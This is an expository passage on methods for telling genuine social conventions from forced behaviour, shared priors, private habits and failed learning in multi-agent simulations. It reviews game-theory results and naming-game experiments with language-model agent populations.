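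Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, gives the general formula for two options, A and B. Let a be the payoff to each agent when both choose A, and b the payoff when both choose B. Let c be the payoff for choosing A against B, and d the payoff for choosing B against A. Then A is the better choice once the share of agents choosing it exceeds

q\* = (b − c) / [(a − d) + (b − c)].

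Rare mistakes favour A if q\* is below one half, as it is for keeping right on the bridge (4/10) and for hunting hares (1/3). Game theorists call such an option risk-dominant, because it is the best choice for an agent that thinks the other agent is equally likely to choose either option.

*Social Norms* (Young, 2007) applies the idea to money. Suppose people can use either of two commodities as both currency and jewellery. A commodity is worth a to its owner as currency if the other person uses it too, and b as jewellery in any case. A population would do best with the commodity that has the larger a + b, but rare mistakes lead it, in the long run, to the one with the larger a + 2b. For example, take invented values of a = 10 and b = 1 for the first commodity, and a = 4 and b = 5 for the second. The first is worth more in total, by 11 to 9, but the population ends up using the second, because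 its a + 2b is larger, by 14 to 12.

In Young's second example, a principal and an agent choose between contracts that give them 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5, respectively. All three contracts are efficient, and each could last as a norm, but the same process favours the even split. A researcher who saw every run end there might suspect that the simulated agents prefer fairness, although they have no such preference.

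How much this matters depends on details that simulation papers often mention only in passing. The wait grows quickly with the size of the population. For a population of 240 to switch away from the left, 97 agents would have to err at the same time, which at a 10% error rate will not happen in any simulation that anyone could run. Ellison (1993) argues in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines play in large populations where anyone may meet anyone. A seed test on populations of this size would find both sides only if some runs began with a large enough majority on the left. If coin tosses decide each agent's starting side, only about 1 run in 1,000 begins that way with 240 agents, compared with 3 in 20 with 24 agents.

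The wait is much shorter if agents meet only their neighbours, as in Ellison's model of agents arranged in a circle, which Weidenholzer describes. Suppose each of the 24 agents meets only the agents on either side of it. An agent with one neighbour who keeps left and one who keeps right gets an average of 9 for keeping right and 8 for keeping left, so it keeps right. If two adjacent agents keep right by mistake, the change therefore spreads by one agent at each end per step, and converts the rest in 11 steps if no further mistakes interfere. With a 5% error rate, some pair of neighbours errs together on about 6% of steps, so the left convention would disappear almost at once instead of lasting for 10 million steps.

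The kind of mistake agents make also affects the result. Bokrantz discusses a variant by the economist Hurkens in which an agent sampling its memory can draw the same game more than once. A single mistake can then fill a whole sample, and in the stag hunt both conventions keep occurring in the long run. Weidenholzer lists further work showing that the long-run prediction changes with the way agents err, and even when options that no agent would sensibly choose are added. Young thinks the result for two options is fairly robust to the form of the learning process, but it would be unwise to rely on that in a simulation with more options.

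To find out whether mistakes explain the agreement, the researcher can start some runs on the alternative and time how long it lasts. A population that starts in the lava will leave as soon as its members compare payoffs, even if none of them makes a mistake, whereas one that starts on the left of the bridge will stay there for thousands of steps.

### Options that stand out

Populations can also agree from the start because one option catches every agent's attention. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. In one of his informal experiments, he asked 42 people to choose heads or tails, and told them they would win if they matched a partner they could not talk to. Matching on tails would have won them just as much, but 36 chose heads.

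A leaning like that in each agent makes the population's outcome almost certain. If 24 agents each start on heads with a probability of 36/42 and then follow the majority, heads will have the majority at the start in all but about 1 run in 28,000. A researcher who ran the simulation 20 times, or even 2,000, would probably see only heads, although a population that started on tails would stay there.

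Which option stands out to people depends on their background. In the 1950s, Schelling asked students where they would try to meet a stranger in New York, and many said the information desk at Grand Central Station. He told Steelman in the interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005) that the students came from men's and women's colleges around New England, whose trains all went to that station, so they met their dates there. Students he asked decades later "almost never" gave that answer, although the station was in the same place. Someone who ran a seed test only on students of the 1950s would have attributed their answer to the map of New York, and only a sample with a different background could have corrected the error.

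Simulated agents can have focal points without any idea of what others expect, often because of how the program breaks ties. When several actions look equally good, many standard routines return the first one in the list. If "left" comes before "right" in the code, untrained agents all start on the left, and every run of the wide bridge ends there. Reversing the list sends every run to the right. Reversing it would not change what agents do at the lava, because the lava is equally hot either way.

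Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, took this precaution with more than 20 language models. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which players try to give the same answer without communicating. Each question had 90 trials spread over three random orders of the answers. They measured agreement with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If mⱼ of n players choose answer j, the index is

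Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

For Schelling's coin it is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) = 0.75, compared with about 0.5 for players who choose at random. The shuffling was worthwhile, because the models relied heavily on cues such as the order of the options. When GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer, it often produced an elaborate justification and then fell back on a rule such as taking the first answer in the shuffled list. (Models trained on similar data may share many other leanings, which shuffling does not remove.)

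The experiments also varied the instructions. Players in one condition picked an answer, in another they guessed what a partner would pick, and in a third they tried to coordinate. Comparing the conditions distinguishes players who share a taste from players who are trying to match each other. If agents choose the same option without being rewarded for agreeing, their agreement does not depend on the other agents. In Amsterdam, the human players agreed more often when they tried to coordinate, and they favoured a different kind of answer.

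Another precaution is to design the options so that none stands out. Young's 2015 review describes a bargaining experiment by Gallo in which six buyers each faced the same computerised seller over 50 rounds. Buyer and seller each demanded a share of 17 units, and received it only if the two demands added up to 17 or less. Gallo chose 17 because it does not divide evenly by two or three. He counted a norm when at least five of the six buyers demanded the same amount for four rounds in a row. That happened in 11 of 13 groups, and the buyers' share ranged from 9 to 14 units. With 18 units, an even split would have been an obvious candidate in every group, and the range might have been much narrower.

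### Large groups that reach the same result

Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, found that larger populations ended up closer together than smaller ones, even though they contain more ideas. They recruited 1,480 people in the United States, all with English as a first language, and randomly assigned them to 80 pairs and 60 larger groups, 15 each of 6, 8, 24 and 50 people. Nobody knew how large their group was.

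The players had to name unfamiliar shapes. The researchers drew a smooth series of 1,500 shapes, each slightly different from the last, with no natural boundaries between kinds. A round went as follows:

1. The program paired each player with a random member of the group and made one of them the speaker.
2. Both players saw the same three shapes, in different orders, and the speaker also saw which was the target.
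3. The speaker typed a label of up to six characters.
4. The hearer chose a shape. Both earned 10 cents if it was the target and lost 1 cent if it wasn't.

Everyone played at least 100 rounds and never saw the same shape twice, so a label was useful more than once only if it covered a range of shapes. Across the experiment, players introduced nearly 5,000 labels, and each group ended with a few that worked.

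Guilbeault and colleagues compared the final vocabularies with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two groups share by the number that appear in either. If two groups each use three labels and share two of them, they score 2/4, or 50%. The average score was 6% for pairs, 35% for groups of 24 and 50% for groups of 50. Different pairs also drew the boundaries between categories in different places, but the boundaries did not differ significantly between groups of 50. Giving the pairs more rounds entrenched their differences.

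The explanation is that a few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many players independently, while thousands of others occurred to only one or two. Earlier research suggests that a label spreads through a group once it has reached a critical mass, which Guilbeault and colleagues set at a quarter of the members. One person is half of a pair, so even an unusual label can win there, whereas in a group of 50, 13 people have to think of a label before it spreads.

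Suppose that 40% of people think of a common label and 5% think of a rare one. Both percentages are invented. The table gives the chance that at least a quarter of a group will think of each label.

| Group size | Members needed | Common label | Rare label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 64% | 10% |
| 8 | 2 | 89% | 6% |
| 24 | 6 | 96% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 13 | 99% | Less than 1 in a million |

Each rare label has only a small chance of winning, but there are thousands of them, so a pair of agents often settles on one. In a large group, rare labels almost never win.

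This could still mean that "crab" is simply the best description of the shape, which would make the agreement closer to a forced behaviour. Two findings count against this. Players in pairs often tried "crab" and "bunny", but the labels regularly failed to catch on. The researchers also ran six groups of 24 in which 37% of the members were confederates trained to use rare labels. The confederates said "sumo" for the shapes that other groups called "crab". "Crab" came up in all six groups, but "sumo" beat it each time. These groups had 58% of their labels in common, more than ordinary groups of the same size, but large groups would almost never have reached those shared labels unaided.

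This is a reason to vary the number of agents in a simulation. If populations of 4 settle on different behaviours across seeds and populations of 100 all settle on the same one, the large populations are probably amplifying a leaning that their members share. At the lava, populations of every size behave the same way, and so does a single agent.

When members share a leaning, the first convention a population reaches is more predictable in a large population than in a small one. Large populations are also slower to leave a convention once they reach it. Ellison's result, in which large populations preserve their differences, concerns this later stage, so it does not conflict with the first point.

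### Bans that every lasting society has

In the cases so far, a different behaviour could have become established instead. Some rules have no such alternative, and whether they count as norms depends on how "norm" is defined.

Suppose agents on the bridge can run instead of walking. Running saves an agent time worth 2, but it loosens the planks, and the bridge falls if most agents run. One runner makes no noticeable difference. While the bridge stands and nobody penalises runners, an agent gets 12 for running and 10 for walking, whatever the others do, so they all run and the bridge soon falls. If agents impose a penalty of 5 on runners, running yields 7, so they walk. In every simulation where the bridge survives, agents therefore end up walking and penalising anyone who runs.

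In these runs, the environment rewards each agent for running, but the agents walk because others punish those who don't. The seed test finds no difference between the runs, which would usually be taken to mean that the environment forced the agents to walk. If norms are defined by sanctions, the ban on running is a social norm, even if every lasting population has it. If the definition requires several possible equilibria, the ban counts only if a population without it could also have lasted. Young uses the second definition in *Social Norms*. He accepts that disapproval and punishment uphold many norms, but applies the word only where there is more than one equilibrium, as when people can either queue or push.

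Real bans on harmful acts are often supported both by sanctions and by the acts' other consequences. Schelling told Steelman that Israel did not use its nuclear weapons in the 1973 war, although it had clear military targets. He thought fear of worldwide condemnation was a reasonable explanation, but suspected that Israel also held back because its enemies would have been likely to acquire and use nuclear weapons if it had used its own. The condemnation is a sanction, but the danger from other countries' weapons would remain even if nobody disapproved.

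In a simulation, the researcher can train new agents without sanctions, as in the no-taboo condition of the berry experiments, and see whether they run. The researcher should also report the simulations in which the bridge fell. Dropping these as failures leaves only populations with a ban, which creates some of the agreement that the test detects.

### Runs that failed to learn

The opposite error is to see a convention in runs that differ for some other reason. The simplest reason is that some populations never solved the problem. Suppose that in 17 of 20 runs of the original lava world every agent finds the bridge, and in the other 3 no agent does, so all stay on their own side. If the researcher scores each agent 1 for crossing and 0 for staying, agents in the same run always have the same score, so 100% of the variance lies between runs, compared with 88% for the genuine convention about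 left and right.

A low reward is the first sign that a population has failed to learn, since agents that stay put get 0 and agents that cross get 10. It is not proof, because a population at an equilibrium can also get less than it could. This happens in populations that keep left when everyone would get 12 by keeping right, and in populations that hunt hares. To distinguish these cases from a failure to learn, the researcher can check whether one agent could do better by changing alone. This means holding all the other agents' policies fixed and training a single agent from scratch. In the runs that failed, the new agent goes from 0 to 10 once it happens to find the bridge. In a population that keeps left, the new agent gets only 6 whenever it tries the right, so it goes back to the left.

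Stability over time is a second check, and it too has limits. Gallo's two groups without a norm may only have needed more than 50 rounds, as the groups that did agree took 33 on average. Other populations would never get there. Bokrantz describes a game from Young's work in which one player has to yield and the other has to go first. The one who yields gets 1, the other gets √2, and if both make the same choice they get nothing. If both players remember the whole of the same recent history, and that history contains only failures to coordinate, they do the same calculation and reach the same answer every time. Both yield or both push forward, forever. (The odd payoff of √2 ensures that the two options never come out exactly equal, so the players never have a tie to break.)

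Runs that begin with a few lucky successes could escape this trap, so some seeds would lead to coordination and others to failure, however long the simulation ran. The trap would be visible in the rewards, because trapped players get 0, while either convention would give them at least 1. Letting each player see only part of the history is enough to break the symmetry.

### Habits that agents form alone

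Agents can also learn successfully and settle on arbitrary behaviours without having a convention between them. Philosophers since Lewis have mostly treated arbitrary solutions to coordination problems as a matter for groups, but O'Connor (2026) argues in *Convention for One* that a single person can have them too. In one of her examples, Kate takes a pill if she wakes at night. She can't remember in the morning whether she took it, so she tips the bottle over as a sign that she has, though an upright bottle would have worked as well. In another, Tori has to feed her cats once a day and always does it before bed. In a third, Banin could write each programming project in either of two languages, but he started with Python and stays with it.

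The philosopher Andrei Marmor denied that this was possible, because coordination is a problem only for people who don't know what the others will do, and everyone knows their own past behaviour. O'Connor replies that people forget, and that remembering takes effort. Kate in the morning depends on a signal from Kate at night, just as one person depends on another. Other habits don't involve memory. Banin, for example, sticks to Python because learning a second language would take time.

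O'Connor calls these habits conventions because they solve a coordination problem in one of several possible ways. If a convention is something agents follow because others do, these are only private habits. She agrees that there is "little or no normativity" in her examples, since nobody would blame Banin for changing language. Her argument matters here because it shows that arbitrary behaviour, which has workable alternatives and depends on an accident of history, can last for years without a society.

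In the seed test, private habits can look like a convention when a run contains few agents. With many agents, their choices usually cancel out. If agents choose a side independently, the share of the variance that lies between runs is about 4% for 24 agents, 25% for 4 and 100% for 1. In a population of 4, all the agents will choose the same side by chance in one run out of eight, so about 2 or 3 runs in a set of 20 would appear to have a convention.

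Two agents who deal only with each other are an intermediate case. In *Social Norms*, Young imagines two people who can share a dollar if they agree on how to divide it. If one expects 43 cents and the other 57, neither gains by asking for more, so they are at an equilibrium. Young doesn't call this split a norm because it is peculiar to those two, whereas an even split is a norm because it is customary among people in general. A simulation that keeps agents in fixed pairs can produce many such private bargains, and runs with only one pair will differ from seed to seed.

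How long a behaviour lasts is a poor guide to whether it is private. O'Connor expects individual habits to be generally less stable, since only one person has to change. Tori could decide tomorrow to start feeding her cats in the morning. But Banin's habit is hard to break, and a learning agent that has stopped exploring may likewise have a fixed habit that no other agent helps to maintain.

A better check is to train agents alone in the same world. If their habits are just as fixed and split between the options in the same proportions, interaction with other agents isn't needed to explain the habits. An agent with a private habit also loses nothing when it meets agents with a different one, whereas an agent that keeps left on the original wide bridge drops from 10 to 6 when the others keep right.

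### Worlds that early agents have changed

One of O'Connor's examples raises a different problem. Ryan has to walk through the snow every day to reach his chickens, whose coop has a front door and a back door. If he always uses the same door, the snow on that path stays trampled down. He starts with the front door and keeps using it. He doesn't have to remember anything or follow anyone, because his earlier walks have made the front path easier.

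The same thing can happen on a larger scale in a simulation where agents' actions have lasting effects on the environment. Suppose two identical bridges, east and west, cross the lava. Each can carry only limited traffic in its first days, before the planks set, and the one that most agents happen to use early on collapses. From then on, everyone uses the other bridge. Agents end up on the east bridge in about half of the runs and the west bridge in the other half, and all agents within a run use the same one, which is the strongest possible result on the seed test.

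But an agent that arrives after the collapse faces the original lava world, where it has to take the only bridge. The agents whose actions left only one bridge may no longer be there. The seed test correctly shows that the bridge the population uses depends on history, but that doesn't mean the agents are now following a convention.

A shared behaviour is a convention if the group could bring the alternative back by changing together. If all Ryan's neighbours shared the coop and switched to the back door together, they would soon tread a new path through the snow that served as well as the old one. Each of them uses the front door because the others keep its path clear, so using it is a convention. If everyone in the lava world turned back to the fallen bridge, they would still have no way across, so the environment forces their behaviour.

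A researcher can separate the effects of the agents from those of the world they have changed by putting new, untrained agents in the final world and the old agents in a fresh copy with both bridges standing. If the new agents all use the surviving east bridge throughout training, even when each is alone, the layout is responsible. If the old agents keep to the east bridge in the fresh world, they have also acquired a habit or a convention, and the researcher needs further experiments on how they respond to one another to tell which. The researcher must save the final state of the world from each run, as well as the agents' behaviour, to know that this swap is needed.

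### Observations that separate the causes

In the table, "alone" means that an agent learns in the same world without any others.

| What the runs do | Possible cause | Observation that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Forced behaviour | Agents learn it alone, and a population that starts on an alternative leaves it without needing any mistakes |
| Agree | Rare mistakes over a long time | A population that starts on the alternative stays there for a long time, and shorter runs or lower error rates leave more runs on it |
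| Agree | An option that stands out | Reordering, relabelling or recolouring the options changes which one wins |
| Agree | A large population amplifying a shared leaning | Small populations split, and a committed minority can establish a different behaviour |
| Agree | A norm with fixed content | New agents that learn without sanctions do what the norm forbids |
| Differ | A convention | An agent that changes alone does worse, and would do better if the others changed too |
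| Differ | Failed or unfinished learning | The average is still moving, or an agent that changes alone does better |
| Differ | Private habits | Agents form equally fixed habits alone, and lose nothing by meeting agents with other habits |
| Differ | A world that early agents changed | New agents copy the old behaviour in the final world, even alone, but split between the options in a fresh one |

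## Do language-model agents form conventions or repeat their training?

The learning agents in the berry fields started training with no prior knowledge. Language-model agents have already been trained on a vast amount of text, and if every agent in every run uses the same model, they all start with the same preferences. These preferences, called a shared prior, can lead every run to the same behaviour even when the environment doesn't favour any. When the agents come to agree, they may also only be reproducing descriptions in their training text of how people do so. Researchers have argued about this mainly over one experiment, the naming game.

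### How the naming game works

In the naming game, a population has to agree on a name with nobody in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which the journal *Science Advances* published in 2025, used 24 agents that all ran on the same language model. The game goes as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
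2. Each agent reads the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five interactions, which shows both players' choices and the points it earned.
3. Both agents choose a letter at the same time.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. Both agents add the result to their records, and the program picks another pair.

Agents that choose at random match one time in ten and lose an average of 35 points per interaction, while agents that have all settled on one letter gain 100 each time. All ten letters earn the same points, so the environment favours none of them. The instructions describe a game between Player 1 and Player 2 without mentioning a population.

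In 2015, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli had people play a naming game. Participants played with one partner at a time and could not see the whole population, yet groups came to share a single name. The result depended on who could meet whom. *Synchronising institutions and value systems* describes the study as showing that simple changes to a population's network can produce a global convention without any institution to guide it.

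### Which letters won

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested four language models, all since superseded: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Populations of agents reached agreement whichever model they used. Llama 3 agents also reached agreement in populations of 200 and in populations that could choose from the whole alphabet.

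The researchers ran the ten-letter game 40 times each with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 27 times with Claude and 20 times with Llama 2. Different runs ended on different letters, but some letters came up much more often than others, and the most common ones varied by model. One possible reason is that individual agents already prefer certain letters. When the list included the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose A before they had any memory, and their populations settled on A.

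But individual preferences don't explain everything. The researchers also tested a version with only two letters, Q and M, and compared the winning letters with the choices of agents that had no memory yet.

| Model | First choices that were M | Runs won by M | Runs won by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 4 |

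None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from one half. Llama 3 agents even leaned slightly towards Q, the letter that lost all 40 runs. (The Claude result may be chance, since a fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.)

A researcher who relied on the seed test would conclude that the Claude populations had a convention and that the environment had forced the Llama 3 populations to choose M, although both had the same environment. The conclusion can also change with the names the agents choose from. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24 of 40.

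Starting populations on the losing letter is more informative. When every agent's memory contained only Q, Llama 3 populations stayed on Q. Their choice of M is therefore a convention, because another shared choice could have lasted. Llama 3.1 populations immediately abandoned Q for M. Their choice of M is not a convention in that sense, because Q could not last among them. The environment did not force it either, since both letters earned exactly the same reward, so something in the agents ruled out Q.

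### A bias that shows only after a few rounds

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause by recording how Llama 3.1 agents made their first three choices. At the second interaction, agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. They therefore treated the two letters almost alike, and M's overall share was still close to half, at 48.7%.

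Agents began to favour M at the third interaction, most clearly after failing to match their partners twice. Among agents that had failed both times, those that had played M and then Q chose M next with a probability of 0.85, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q next with a probability of only 0.45. These probabilities would be equal if agents treated the letters alike. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, M's share rose to 56.3%. Agents then met M more often, so they matched on it and repeated it more often.

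This bias is a shared prior that shows only after certain experiences. The researchers call it a collective bias because agents show no preference on their first choice and need to interact to build up the histories that reveal one. That fairly describes how the bias comes to matter, but a researcher could get the same lopsided answer by giving a single agent the same two-round history.

Checking agents' first choices, a common precaution that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert took, can't detect a preference that appears only after a mismatch.

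*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) examined many more word pairs and much larger populations. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers made a table of how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then ran the simulations from that table without querying the model again.

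Interaction sometimes strengthened individual agents' preference, sometimes created a preference where they had none, and sometimes reversed it. Populations of Qwen QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents favoured "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations favoured "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies. Above a certain population size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size was 2 agents for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Large human groups amplify common ideas in a similar way, but the choice of an agent population can become predictable even if no member starts with a preference.

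### The data-leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that Flint Ashery and colleagues' agents developed conventions spontaneously. As one objection, they point out that the simulation code contains the classic naming game's pruning rule, under which two agents that match discard all their other names. This rule makes another match on the same name more likely whatever the language model does, so they think it trivial that agents keep choosing a name that has worked.

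Some critics' main objection is data leakage, where researchers test a model on material that was in its training data. Language models were probably trained on the scientific literature on coordination games. An agent that recognises such a game may converge because the literature reports that players usually do. Its behaviour would look the same as that of an agent working out a convention with others.

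Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognise the game by describing it to 14 of them, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that players would converge on a single choice.

Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the names would not solve the problem, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game. A completely new game might solve it, but the game would have to represent some human behaviour worth studying, and researchers would need to know that it did so correctly. They see no general solution without strict control over the training data, and they think the problem affects any simulation in which language models reproduce a known social phenomenon.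 They add that the problem also affects people, since economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than others do.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game. Because the rule applies to one pair at a time and treats all names alike, it can't explain why pairs that first agreed on different names later came together, or why some names win more often than others. Flint and colleagues' later simulations support this reply, because their agents could choose either word at every turn and populations still nearly always agreed.

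On leakage, the reply argues that relying on what the models already knew would lead them to the wrong strategy. The researchers asked each model five times whether it was playing against one player or a population, and every answer was one player. GPT-4.1 had told Barrie and Törnberg that rational players "lock in" to their first successful choice. That works for two players, but it would prevent general agreement in a population because different pairs would lock in different names. Llama 3.1 agents usually switched instead. An agent that had matched on M and then met a partner playing Q switched to Q 84% of the time, and one that had matched on Q and then met a partner playing M switched to M 94% of the time.

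Flint Ashery and colleagues also cite experiments in which they planted agents that always chose a different name. Large enough groups of these agents overturned an established convention, which should not happen if the other agents were following a script for maintaining it. A script also would not explain why Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without planted agents while other models' populations kept it. A model that recognises a game may still respond only to the instructions in its prompt, though the researchers concede that this is hard to test. They accept that leakage could spoil other experiments. When they informally questioned models about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of some money and the other may reject it, most of the models' answers gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

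A language model could have learned from its training text to repeat what works and to copy a partner after a failure. None of these experiments rules that out, so they are weak evidence about how people, or agents without such knowledge, form conventions. But where the rule came from doesn't settle whether a population that follows it has a convention. A driver who learned from a book to do as others do still keeps left because the others do. A model also can't learn from a textbook on coordination games whether to choose M or Q. For someone trying to tell a convention from forced behaviour, a shared preference for a particular name is a bigger problem than knowledge of the game.

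### Agreement from the first interaction

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found an extreme case of such a preference. The study introduces SILICA, a set of experiments for comparing language-model agents with people. Its naming game also has 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. The study tested 12 open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download, with 30 baseline runs each. A run counted as reaching a convention once 95% of its last 50 interactions were matches. Eight models reached a convention in every run, two did in 90% of runs, and two never did.

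Six models reached a convention after exactly 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. In the five for which Bin Tareaf had kept detailed records, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 interactions. If agents chose at random, the chance of 20 matches in a row would be 1 in 10²⁰. Agents in their first interaction have no memory of anyone else's choices, so they cannot have been adjusting to one another.

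The agents had all seen the names in the same order, and the program substituted the first name whenever it couldn't parse a reply. Bin Tareaf therefore repeated the game with a separate random order for each agent, and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. Seven of the eight models tested still reached agreement in every run. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. The five models that had agreed instantly now took 75 to 129 interactions, and Gemma 2, a small Google model, took 250 instead of 130. These six models all still settled on the same name.

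The environment can't explain why the same name kept winning, because every name carried the same reward. Once the order varied, agents no longer matched from the start, so they did negotiate, but negotiation alone would not favour one name either. A shared prior combined with negotiation can produce a consistent winner. Suppose, as an invented example, that each agent first chooses A with a probability of 40% and each of the other nine names with a probability of 6.7%. Two new agents then match only 20% of the time (0.4² + 9 × 0.067² = 0.2), so the population still has to settle on a name. But A starts with six times as much support as any rival and will win nearly every run.

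Bin Tareaf also ran the classic naming game with simple rule-following agents, which took a median of 2,076 interactions to agree. Even with separate orderings, every language model that reached agreement did so at least twice as fast. This suggests that the prior contributed to the models' agreement.

The repeat experiment changed both the order of the names and the treatment of unreadable replies, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the instant agreement. Three runs are also too few to estimate how often another name would win. All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the results may not hold for larger ones. The results also depended on the wording of the instructions. When Bin Tareaf presented the agents' persona as a table instead of a sentence, the share of Phi-3 runs that formed a convention fell from 90% to zero. A self-interested persona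 raised the share from zero to 100% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

### A new seed is not a new upbringing

In the berry experiments, a new seed could restart the training, so each population learned separately. For language-model agents, a new seed changes which agents meet and which of several likely words an agent produces, but the model's training stays the same. Forty runs with Llama 3 therefore show how chance can affect a population of these agents. Because all forty runs share the same training, they count as only one sample for testing whether differently trained agents would have chosen differently.

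Training a large model afresh for every run would be far too expensive. Researchers instead try to remove possible priors one at a time.

Shuffling the options separately for each agent rules out agreement based on position in the list. The agents may still share a preference for one of the names, as SILICA shows.

Invented labels rule out preferences based on what a name means or how common it is. Flint Ashery and colleagues tried pairs of random six-character strings and kept only those for which the model had almost no initial preference. Llama 3 populations still favoured one string over the other. The researchers also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Its preference for "hsa1P6" over "XtmT2C" rose from 50.6% on the first choice to 63% on the second, so instruction training isn't needed to produce the bias. A model can also still recognise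 the game when the labels are strange.

Some models appear to be neutral between invented labels. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) used three meaningless strings, such as "fmhja", and shuffled them for every choice. In each interaction, one agent chose a label and another added it to its memory of the last 20 labels. There were no rewards, and the instructions did not mention agreement. Populations of 24 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that began with empty memories still reached agreement, and the string they agreed on varied with the random seed. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes the same process with 24 GPT-4o agents. A random early choice enters other agents' memories, they treat it as evidence of what to say, and the population amplifies it.

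These are the clearest cases of language-model agents following one another to an outcome that neither the environment nor a shared prior determined. Without rewards, though, the agents gain nothing by matching. They agree because a language model tends to continue the pattern in its context, so the result fits Millikan's definition of a convention better than Lewis's.

Mixing different models in one population can reveal a preference peculiar to one of them. If Llama 3.1 agents abandon Q among themselves but keep it in a mixed population, the outcome depends on which models are present. Models in a mixed population may still share leanings, since developers train them on much of the same text.

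Mixing models also creates a new reason for runs to agree. Minegishi and colleagues tested seven model families, including GPT-5 and Gemini, with 108 trials for each. In each trial they mixed models from one family, for example eight agents each of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and filled each agent's memory with a label assigned to its model. In every family, the most capable model's label won most often. When they instead mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, not far from one third each.

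Their explanation uses the replicator dynamics, the same equation that O'Connor uses for options with unequal payoffs. If xₖ is the share of label k in what the population says, then

rate of change of xₖ = xₖ × [wₖxₖ − Σ wₗxₗ²],

where the sum runs over all the labels. In place of a payoff, wₖ is the "assertion strength" of the model that began with label k. An agent with an assertion strength of zero says each label as often as the label appears in its memory. A higher value means that it says the majority label more often than that, so it is less easily swayed by the occasional different one.

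Minegishi and colleagues estimate strengths of 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52 for three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, from largest to smallest. When each label has a third of the population, the expression in square brackets is 0.13 for the largest model's label, 0.05 for the middle one's and −0.18 for the smallest one's. So the smallest model's label shrinks from the start, while the largest model's label grows fastest. The largest model's label won 78% of the trials, but this is not an independent test because the strengths were estimated from the same trials. The researchers leave open whether anyone could predict the winner by measuring assertion strength in advance.

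A researcher using mixed populations should rotate the labels among the models from run to run. If the winning label changes with the rotation, the agents are following a particular model, but if the same label wins in every run, they share a preference for it.

Rewarding mismatches tests whether agents match in order to earn points. Agents that respond to the points should stop matching and spread out over the names, while agents following a habit or a remembered script will carry on as before. SILICA includes a version that rewards mismatches. Bin Tareaf reports that this did not reverse the finding that conventions form, and takes this as a sign that the finding is robust. The result may also be a reason for caution, because if the agents kept matching when it lost them points, the reward was not their reason for matching in the original game either, as Barrie and Törnberg suspected.

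### Separating scarcity from the agents' dispositions

The naming game is easier to interpret than most simulations because its environment is neutral. When the environment also affects what agents do, researchers can vary it separately from the agents' starting dispositions. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, did this with a simulated lake from which agents catch fish. A round goes as follows:

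1. Each agent decides how much effort to put into fishing, then eats a fixed amount.
2. It may pay to punish another agent.
3. It sees how some of the others have fared.
4. The agents propose norms in ordinary language and vote for one, which the program announces to everyone.

Nobody tells the agents how their actions translate into payoffs, which makes it harder for them to apply a strategy they have read about.

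If the lake can hold K fish and R remain after the catch, the stock grows by rR(1 − R/K) before the next round. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full, at rK/4. The researchers compared a harsh lake (r = 0.2) with a rich one (r = 0.6), so the largest sustainable catch per round was 5% of capacity in the harsh lake and 15% in the rich one.

The researchers set each agent's starting disposition with a short sentence in its instructions. An altruistic agent might read "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish one "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Populations were all altruistic, all selfish or mixed. The researchers ran every combination ten times with each of seven language models, for up to 50 rounds, and recorded how long each society lasted before the fish ran out or an agent starved.

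| Source of the variation in survival time | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6% | 28% |
| Starting disposition | 2% (not significant) | 2% |
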